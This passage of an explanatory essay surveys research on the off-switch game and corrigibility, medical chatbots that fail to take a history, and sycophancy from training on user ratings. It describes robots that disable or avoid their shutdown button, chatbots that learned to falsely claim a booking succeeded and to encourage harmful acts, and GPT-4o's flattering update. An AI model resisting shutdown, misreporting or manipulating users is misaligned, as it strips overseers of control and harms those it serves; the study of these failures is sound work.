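This falls to 2 when $e = 0.4$, and the robot does better to act if $e is any higher. When the stakes are equal either way, the robot should wait if she is wrong less often than it would be by acting. A robot that is certain the action is good expects never to be wrong by acting, so any chance of human error makes waiting worse.

A robot should sometimes act rather than defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. If the car is 99% sure that it should keep driving, it should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

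### The theorem and its conditions

Let $U$ be what the action is worth to the person, and let $\Delta$ be the value of waiting minus the value of the robot's next best option. If she lets the robot go ahead when $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise, then

$$\Delta = \min\big\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\big\}$$

For the papers, this is 4, the smaller of 6 and 4, which matches the difference between waiting (6) and acting (2). Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, waiting is strictly better. Dragan counts this among the benefits of treating a person's orders as information about the reward.

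The proof assumes that the person chooses perfectly, that asking her has no downside, that the game lasts one round, and that the robot's beliefs about $U$ are correct.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax the first assumption by making her noisily rational, so that she lets the robot go ahead with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)}$$

Here a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. With $\beta = 5$ and 10 points at stake either way, she decides wrongly 12% of the time, and waiting is worth 4.8. With only 1 point at stake, she decides wrongly 45% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.15 and acting is worth 0.2. The robot therefore asks about important papers but clears away junk mail without asking. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates her preferences with a machine-learning model. If she isn't fully rational,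 the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

A robot can be too unsure to help people well. If it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it keeps asking about things it should already know, and if it has no idea what people want, it can't choose a sensible action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

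### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the papers are rubbish, although the evidence justifies only 60%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it acts. At the justified 60%, acting is worth only 2 and waiting is worth 5. A wrong model of the person can have the same effect. If the robot is correctly 60% sure about the papers but thinks the person errs half the time, it values acting at 2 and waiting at only 1, so it still acts.

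In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) built a series of small games around this problem. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games, and a *corrigible* system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In these games, a risky action is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. In one case in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. The robot doesn't know such errors are possible. The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. No run is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever orders she gives.

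Carey then added a shutdown button and tried several ways of making the robot respect it:

| Design | What the faulty robot does | Can the person gain on average? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey | Ignores the order | No |
| Programmers hard-code it to obey | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 points |
| Hard-coded, but the robot can avoid the button | Avoids the button | No |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | No, 0 points |
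| Same reward for shutting down as for carrying on; avoiding the button costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| Same, but avoiding the button gains a little | Avoids the button | No |

The last two designs differ only in whether avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off or slightly better off. It might be better off if, for example, it could reuse the button's parts.

These games don't contradict the theorem, because the faulty robot's beliefs about the reward are wrong. The robot could be designed to allow for a sign error, much as inverse reward design treats the written reward only as evidence. But Carey argues that a designer would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, and that computing with so much uncertainty is intractable. He also considers a safeguard from Milli and colleagues, in which the robot first checks whether it can predict the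 person's orders and defers permanently if it can't. This fails if the robot's model treats two different actions as the same one. The robot then predicts her orders perfectly but may carry out the wrong action every time.

Carey prefers a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even when the rest of the program is badly wrong. This seems right for an emergency switch, since faulty beliefs may have caused the emergency.

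Even without a programming error, small changes to the game can remove the robot's reason to defer. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave show this for three of the game's assumptions: that it has a single round, that the person is rational, and that asking for feedback carries no penalty. In the papers' example, if the penalty for asking is more than 4 points, the robot acts without asking, even though the person never makes a mistake. They add that a robot that defers imperfectly might still avoid the most catastrophic outcomes.

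### When the person and the robot see different things

In the original game, the robot knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, someone wants to delete some files, and her assistant has obtained code that may do it. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

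| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for the user's approval, she does best by approving the code only on version 2.0, and the average payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. She still approves only on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking her, even though it shares her goal and she is perfectly rational.

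If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could make the right choice in all four cases, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But partial communication can make things worse. In some games they construct, allowing the assistant one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting.

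Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer to her less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of the version number. If she can see the whole number, it runs one of the two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. She is better off by that measure, so the loss of deference matters only if the payoff leaves out something she cares about. Garber and colleagues don't know how often such cases arise outside their examples.

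Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* builds in deference instead of deriving it from doubt. The system has five goals, including deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and doing the task. They are strictly ranked, so success on a lower goal never makes up for failing a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in the partially observed game. This is closer to Carey's approach, although the designer still has to specify what counts as deferring.

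### A robot that has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could instead disable its switch, watch her for a while and find out for certain whether the papers matter. If the delay reduces the payoff by half a point, this plan is worth 5.5 points. Waiting for a decision from someone who errs 10% of the time is worth 5, so the robot disables its switch.

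*updated deference*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, develops this into a general objection. Doubt gives a robot a reason to defer only while people know something about its goal that it can't find out for itself. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over the goals it still considers possible and pursues the result like any fixed goal. A robot that can foresee this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can act on what it will know later.

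This would do little harm if the robot learned the right goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a robot that can't, because it considers only three possibilities: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its programmers rush to switch it off, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

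In replies printed with the article, Russell objects that the example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything people really want. He says that if the robot's final goal were close enough to give people 99.9% of the possible value, they would still do far better than on their own. He adds that "keep observing" is an action, so unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, the robot should propose it and let people decide.

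Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before the robot is certain. He expects any learning rule that people can currently write down to settle on values far from human ones. If someone did find the right rule, people would never need to switch the robot off, but they still wouldn't have a working switch.

Yudkowsky's last point seems correct that the theorem gives a robot a reason to defer to a person while it has something to learn from them, and that this reason can disappear. How dangerous that is depends on whether the robot can learn what people want by watching them.

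### What behaviour cannot reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough. They describe a person by a reward $R$, which represents what she wants, and a *planner* $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all her mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

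Suppose someone always walks to the left-hand office. She may want to be there and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to be anywhere else and be perfectly bad at getting there. Or she may want nothing and walk there out of habit. All three explanations predict the same steps, and more observation wouldn't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Even then, for any reward, some planner (a way of turning rewards into actions) would produce her behaviour.

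When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The explanation in which she wants nothing is among the shortest, because it needs little beyond a description of what she does. An accurate account of human error would probably be much longer, because it would have to include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the shift seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Even if a robot found the true explanation, reversing both the reward and the planner would fit equally well and take hardly any extra code, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from the opposite.

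The robot defers because it treats a press of the off switch as evidence that its action is bad. If it assumed that she always chose wrongly ($e = 1$), it would treat the same press as evidence that the action is good, and waiting would be worth −4. Her behaviour alone could never disprove this assumption.

One way round this is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Noisy rationality is one of them. It rules out the perfectly bad planner, but it misleads a robot when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a method that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit systematic errors. A robot could also look at how someone reaches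 a decision. In their example, Alice stays in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want his money and think, from the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better hand. The robot could tell which from her reasoning, provided it knew what each part of that reasoning meant.

The result supports Dragan's view that a helpful robot needs a model of people, and it shows that no amount of behavioural data can provide the whole model. Designers can supply the missing assumptions, so robots may still be able to learn what people want.

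### Making one move settle the goal

In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, the robot that no move could steer towards shape A had a model of the person that was wrong in a different way, because it assumed the person was thinking only about the blocks.

Their remedy is to reason in four steps. The robot first imagines a person who thinks only about the blocks, then a robot that learns from her, and then a second person who anticipates that robot. Finally, it interprets the real person's move as if she were the second person. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the robot's initial belief in A is 25% and the imagined robot chooses its moves with a little noise. Someone who wants B can then expect 1.76 points if she puts her block on top and 1.20 if she puts it at the side. Someone who wants A can expect −0.24 and 0.80. The top is therefore better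 for B and the side is better for A, so the real robot can infer her goal from her move. The noise is essential because without it both moves would be equally good for either goal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for games they call action-separable. In these games, no move is the best choice for two different goals, and the person can signal a goal without giving up any reward. The person and the robot then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of moves available to each player. The theorem doesn't cover the paperclip game, because the person had to give up a little of her own reward to teach the robot.

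The proof also assumes that she knows the robot's initial belief, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers unlikely in practice for its own, similar model. The proof describes the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, but the researchers also calculated what happens with less reliable people. By their formulas, if someone who wants A mistakenly puts her block on top about a quarter of the time, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in A from 25% to only 40%, so it builds B. If she makes that mistake less than 1% of the time, the robot's belief rises to about 86%. A hard-coded stop button that the robot couldn't avoid would also protect someone who plans her moves less carefully.

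## Medical advice from chatbots when the patient cannot state the problem

The person in the block-building game knew which shape she wanted and only had to communicate it to the robot. Someone with a bad stomach ache may not know what is wrong, how urgent it is, or which facts about herself a doctor would want to hear. If she asks a chatbot for advice, her request is probably underspecified, meaning it leaves out facts the chatbot needs to answer well, and she can't tell which ones.

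### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how much chatbots help people in this position. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised each one until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions each patient might have.

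The researchers asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. They randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

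When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios and the same questions, the models named at least one condition on the doctors' list in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%.

With each model, people named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which works out to about 47% of cases if the chatbot users averaged about a third. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action. Overall, about 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the problem.

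The radiologists who read X-rays with a classifier's help also did worse than the classifier alone, but on average they did no worse than they did unaided. People who used a chatbot, however, were worse at naming the condition than people who used a search engine.

### Where the right answer got lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to see where the models' knowledge went missing:

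| Model | Named a relevant condition when alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, 26 points below the models' rate when they were given the whole scenario. When one did come up, people left it out of their answers about half the time.

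The second loss, when people leave out relevant conditions the models mentioned, matters more. If the models had mentioned a relevant condition in 94.9% of conversations and people had still kept only half of them, about 48% of answers would have included one, roughly the control group's level. If people had told the models nothing extra but kept every relevant condition mentioned, the figure would have been 69%.

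People had trouble choosing among the chatbot's suggestions, as might be expected of people who needed help telling, say, gallstones from indigestion. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34.0% of which were on the doctors' list. People named an average of 1.33 conditions, 38.7% of which were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

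The scoring probably overstates the models' accuracy a bit. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the list, so a model that named many conditions had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. But this can't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, because both groups were people answering the same question.

To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the person's first message left out facts needed to identify the condition, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress. One person seems to have held back a symptom on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions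 against it.

The models made mistakes too. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line. Two people whose scenario was a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, gave GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Only one of them had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed that a doctor would have asked about, so its omission may explain some of the difference in advice, which Bean and colleagues treat as inconsistency.

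### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test medical models on exam questions because this is much cheaper than recruiting a thousand people. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, all about conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were a poor predictor of how well people would do with them. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered that scenario correctly.

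A more realistic test uses a *simulated user*, a program that plays a person. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and ran 300 conversations between it and the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results were also far too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

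The simulation was overoptimistic, and it would also give developers little help in finding the scenarios that cause the most trouble. Where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing an action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real scores.

Simulated users have similar faults outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, which made the assistants look more successful than they were with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. Their excessive cooperation fits the earlier experiment, in which an assistant learned to exploit an overly cooperative simulated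 user.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes more optimistically that simulated users with detailed profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for real ones. That may well be true for many tasks. A profile can describe how someone writes or what she likes, but simulating someone who doesn't know which of her symptoms matter is harder. GPT-4o still has medical knowledge when it is told it has none, and it has probably learned which parts of a scenario a doctor would want to hear.

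### The preformulation gap

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between a vague complaint and a usable clinical question the *preformulation gap*. Doctors close this gap by taking a history, which can settle much of the diagnosis. Hampton and colleagues (1975) studied 80 new outpatients and found that the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

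Most tests of medical AI start after somebody has clearly stated the patient's problem. Hua and colleagues instead wrote four cases that open with a short, misspelled message and reveal the danger later. One patient begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". Over the next three messages, the patient mentions thirst, a "sugar problem", a shot skipped because of not eating, and strange breathing, then plans to go to sleep. The symptoms are signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill.

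In July 2026, the researchers ran each case once on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 runs, the model gave home-care advice in its first reply, before the patient had answered any questions. All three models did this in the vomiting case, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medication. They were more careful with a patient who wrote "chest hurt", probably because chest pain sounds alarming.

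A chatbot could reasonably take the first message at face value if patients mentioned everything that mattered. Suppose 10% of the people who send the vomiting message have diabetes. If nine in ten of those with diabetes would mention it, then by Bayes' rule, a patient who doesn't mention it has about a 1% chance of having it. If only one in five would mention it, the chance is still about 8%. A chatbot therefore needs a human model that includes what patients tend to leave out, which is a good argument for Dragan's thesis outside robotics.

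Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care, and write a summary the patient could read to a clinician. With this instruction, all 12 first replies asked at least three questions relevant to urgency, up from 8, and none gave home-care advice. Ten of the 12 conversations included the summary, up from none.

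The order of advice and questions matters because a sick person may not read to the end. Suppose 2% of the people who send the vomiting message are in danger, and that home-care advice is worth −200 points to them and 1 point to everyone else. Giving the advice immediately is worth $0.98 - 4 = -3.02$ points on average. If asking first takes away 0.1 points but gets everyone the right advice, worth 1 point each, it is worth 0.9. A long reply that starts with the advice and ends with the questions is worth −1.06 if half the readers stop at the advice.

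But the instruction did not make the models ask the right questions. In a second version of the vomiting case, a language model played the patient and revealed only what the chatbot asked about. Diabetes came up before the patient announced a plan that revealed the danger in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of three with it. In the case of a patient with a sore calf, the long car journey that suggested a blood clot came up in all six runs. Once the decisive facts had been mentioned, every model identified the danger and advised more urgent care, so the models had the medical knowledge but did not reliably ask for the facts needed to apply it.

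This was a demonstration with only four cases, which the researchers wrote and scored themselves. No doctors took the same test. The test also included no harmless cases, so a model that questioned everyone at length would not have scored worse. The researchers accept that some advice before the first answer can be reasonable, since most people who think they have food poisoning are not in a diabetic emergency.

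### Testing when a chatbot should ask

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on a much larger set of 500 cases, some of them harmless, rebuilt from medical conversations, consultations and patients' messages. The patient reveals information in up to three steps. At each step, the model should either ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend non-urgent care from a clinician, or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.5 sorted the models' free-text replies into these four actions.

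On the 269 steps set aside for testing, the models took the right action between 33% and 52% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to between 46% and 64%. The models did worst when the right action was to ask for more information. They asked in only 19.0% of these cases, or 33.5% with the instruction, and most often recommended a non-urgent appointment instead. They did much better on cases that needed urgent care, getting 73% right without the instruction and 76% with it.

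The models were also more accurate once the patient had said everything. With the instruction, they averaged 58% on the public part of the test over all steps and 74% on the last step of each case. A test that used only complete cases would have made them look considerably safer.

More caution doesn't solve the problem. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 10% of the cases that needed it, but it told the patient to see a clinician in 57% of the cases that called for a question or self-care. Gemini Pro did so in 15% of those cases, but it failed to recommend a clinician in 64% of the cases that needed one.

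The 19.0% figure may be too low. The researchers limited replies to 300 tokens, roughly 225 words, and estimate that this may have affected 14% of the replies written without the instruction. Chatbots often put their questions at the end, so the limit could have cut some questions off. Deciding whether a reply that mixes advice with questions counts as asking is also partly a matter of judgement. Two human reviewers agreed with GPT-5.5's sorting 95% and 85% of the time. Even so, the models would have to ask far more often for this score to be good.

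Products designed for health questions can have the same problem. Hua, Na and Ayubcha cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too urgent in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home.

### Chatbots that take a history

Current models are much stronger than the ones Bean and colleagues tested between August and October 2024. Better medical knowledge would not have helped much with naming conditions, because the models already did that in 94.9% of cases when they had all the facts, but better questions and clearer explanations might have helped a lot. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, a family doctor and co-author of the trial, says that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". Her claim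 is broader than a trial of three general-purpose chatbots from 2024 can support.

The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a part, and were neither in pain nor frightened. They could only repeat what the scenario said, whereas a real patient can press her stomach and report where it hurts. But they had all the important facts in writing, which real patients don't. The control group was playing a part too, so the role-playing doesn't easily explain why the chatbot users did worse.

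Google's AMIE is designed to take a medical history. It keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the history so that the patient can correct it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a version based on Gemini 2.5 with 100 real patients, who chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment at a Boston clinic.

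For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know which list came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own clinicians, but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. Two other patients turned out, during the conversation, to want to discuss something other than the complaint on record. The researchers had to exclude them because one concern was about pregnancy and the other about mental health, but a good history is supposed to uncover such concerns.

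These results are much better than those of Bean's trial, but AMIE had an easier task. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the patients needed good English and a computer. The study had no control group. Clinicians could read AMIE's list before the appointment, and for 52 patients no test confirmed the clinician's final diagnosis, so AMIE may have influenced some of the diagnoses it was later scored against. Its accuracy remained high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, which suggests that this influence was not the main reason for its success. More importantly, the patients went on to see a clinician, so unlike Bean's participants, they never had to choose from the list themselves.

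*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a larger trial that did have a control group. It randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two health centres to use a history-taking chatbot alone before seeing a specialist, use it with help from staff, or not use it. The chatbot wrote a report for the specialist and shortened the average consultation from 4.4 to 3.1 minutes. Both patients and specialists reported better communication or coordination. Patients who used the chatbot alone did as well as those who had help, which is good evidence that ordinary people can answer a chatbot's questions. But the trial mainly measured time and ratings, and the specialists still made the decisions.

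A chatbot must also make good use of the answers. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, conversations in which a nurse asks the questions, so the models did not have to. The models rated the urgency of each case on a five-level scale. The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

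The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on completed hospital records but worse on the conversations, and reading more of a conversation seldom helped. Their ratings depended mostly on the first four utterances, in which the patient states the main complaint. Deleting these changed the ratings from then on, while deleting later parts made almost no difference. When the models and three clinicians could decide when they had read enough, the clinicians waited longer. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians scored about 0.9 and the best model scored 0.295.

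Language models wrote most of the conversations, but the models being tested also failed to benefit from later information in 50 written by clinicians. This result seems to conflict with the vomiting case, where every model changed its advice once the patient mentioned the missed insulin. Perhaps one alarming fact is hard to overlook, while choosing among five levels of urgency requires weighing many smaller ones.

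### What Microsoft's simulated cases leave out

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, does very well on a benchmark that does require asking questions. The system simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

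In the *New England Journal* cases used in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the system or physician starts with a short summary and has to request everything else from a "gatekeeper", a language model that reveals a finding only in response to a specific question. This is a much better test than an exam question, because a system that doesn't ask about diabetes won't find out whether the patient has it.

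But the summary has already turned the complaint into a clinical problem, and the gatekeeper answers from a case file. A real patient might forget something, play down a symptom or close the chat. The vomiting patient might say she doesn't take insulin because she knows it only as her shot. The test also ends with the diagnosis, so nobody has to understand the advice or act on it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft is planning a hospital study.

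A medical AI can be tested on real cases without having to question a patient. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real cases from a Boston emergency department. The hospital had already treated these patients, so its staff had questioned them and written down what mattered.

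### Why the patient has to stay

Even if models do better alone than with people, removing the patient would not reproduce the 94.9% in Bean's trial. A model working alone there was given a scenario in which three doctors had written down every important fact, so the figure measures what a chatbot could do after somebody else had taken a perfect history. Taking people out could work for some X-rays, because the hospital can send the image to the AI and the image contains much of the evidence.

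A health service could instead let patients use the chatbot without a doctor. Access to the vomiting patient's medical records would give the chatbot her diabetes diagnosis even if she didn't bring it up. But the records wouldn't show that she had skipped a dose since last night, and she might not think to mention it.

She also has to decide whether to go to hospital or go to sleep. A chatbot could make this easier by giving her one clear recommendation instead of several possible conditions, and people would probably disregard fewer correct answers as a result. But the chatbot's mistakes would also become more dangerous, because she would have less reason to question them. The models in Bean's trial chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, even when they had all the facts. Current models may well do better, but a developer can't find out how many patients would follow their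 advice without testing the models with patients.

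## Chatbots trained on approval, and help that changes the person

Testing a chatbot with patients is slow and expensive, but its developer can collect millions of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users for almost nothing. Developers also pay people to rate replies, and they train chatbots on both kinds of rating. But people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them, and a reply can change the person who rates it.

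### From ratings to a reward

Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text, and train it further on examples of good replies. Next, people see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers train a second network, the *preference model*, to give each reply a score $r$ that explains these choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

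This applies the noisily rational model to a rater. If raters prefer reply A to reply B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's, and if they prefer it 90% of the time, A's score is 2.2 higher. In the last step, the chatbot writes replies, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply another score.

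A chatbot trained on human ratings is rewarded for replies that raters like. The method treats each rating as a measure of the reply's quality, but a reply can also earn a higher rating by flattering the rater, sounding confident or leaving out something she doesn't want to hear. A system that maximises ratings can therefore learn *sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

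Suppose people show a chatbot an angry resignation letter and ask whether to send it. A frank reply that advises them to find another job first helps them (worth 1 point), and 60% approve of it. A flattering reply that praises their courage harms them (worth −1), but 90% approve. A system trained only on approval scores these replies at 0.6 and 0.9, so it learns to flatter.

Now suppose the developer also has a grader who judges whether replies help, and gives the grader's score a weight of $w$ and approval the rest. The frank reply wins if

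$$w \times 1 + (1-w) \times 0.6 \;>\; w \times (-1) + (1-w) \times 0.9$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 13%. But a grader who doesn't know the person's finances may not see the harm. If the grader spots it only one time in ten, and otherwise gives the flattering reply 1 point, that reply averages 0.8 from the grader. The frank reply then wins only if $w$ is above 60%, so a fairly small change in the weights can turn a frank chatbot into a flatterer.

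### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this seems to have happened to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, noticeably more eager to please. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways to use memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In the resignation example, this would be like cutting $w$ from 70% to 50%. The frank reply leads 0.88 to 0.83 before the cut and trails 0.80 to 0.85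 after it. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, so the ratings reward may not have been the main cause.

OpenAI's automatic tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. That trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, so it was likely to favour the same agreeable replies as the new reward. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models included avoiding it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI launched it anyway because the users' reactions were positive, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

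The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards, it added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and promised to block launches over behaviour and personality problems, even when the metrics look good. It also decided to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users opt in to a trial before launches.

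Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. This is a misspecified reward on a very large scale, since about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also pointed out that a single default personality can't suit so many people. A chatbot that adapts to each user might suit people better, but it could also learn which users are easiest to exploit.

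### Learning whom to manipulate

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown how this could happen. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and other language models rated its replies on the users' behalf. The researchers then trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

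In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and, in conversations resembling therapy, to encourage people who wanted to take drugs or steal. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

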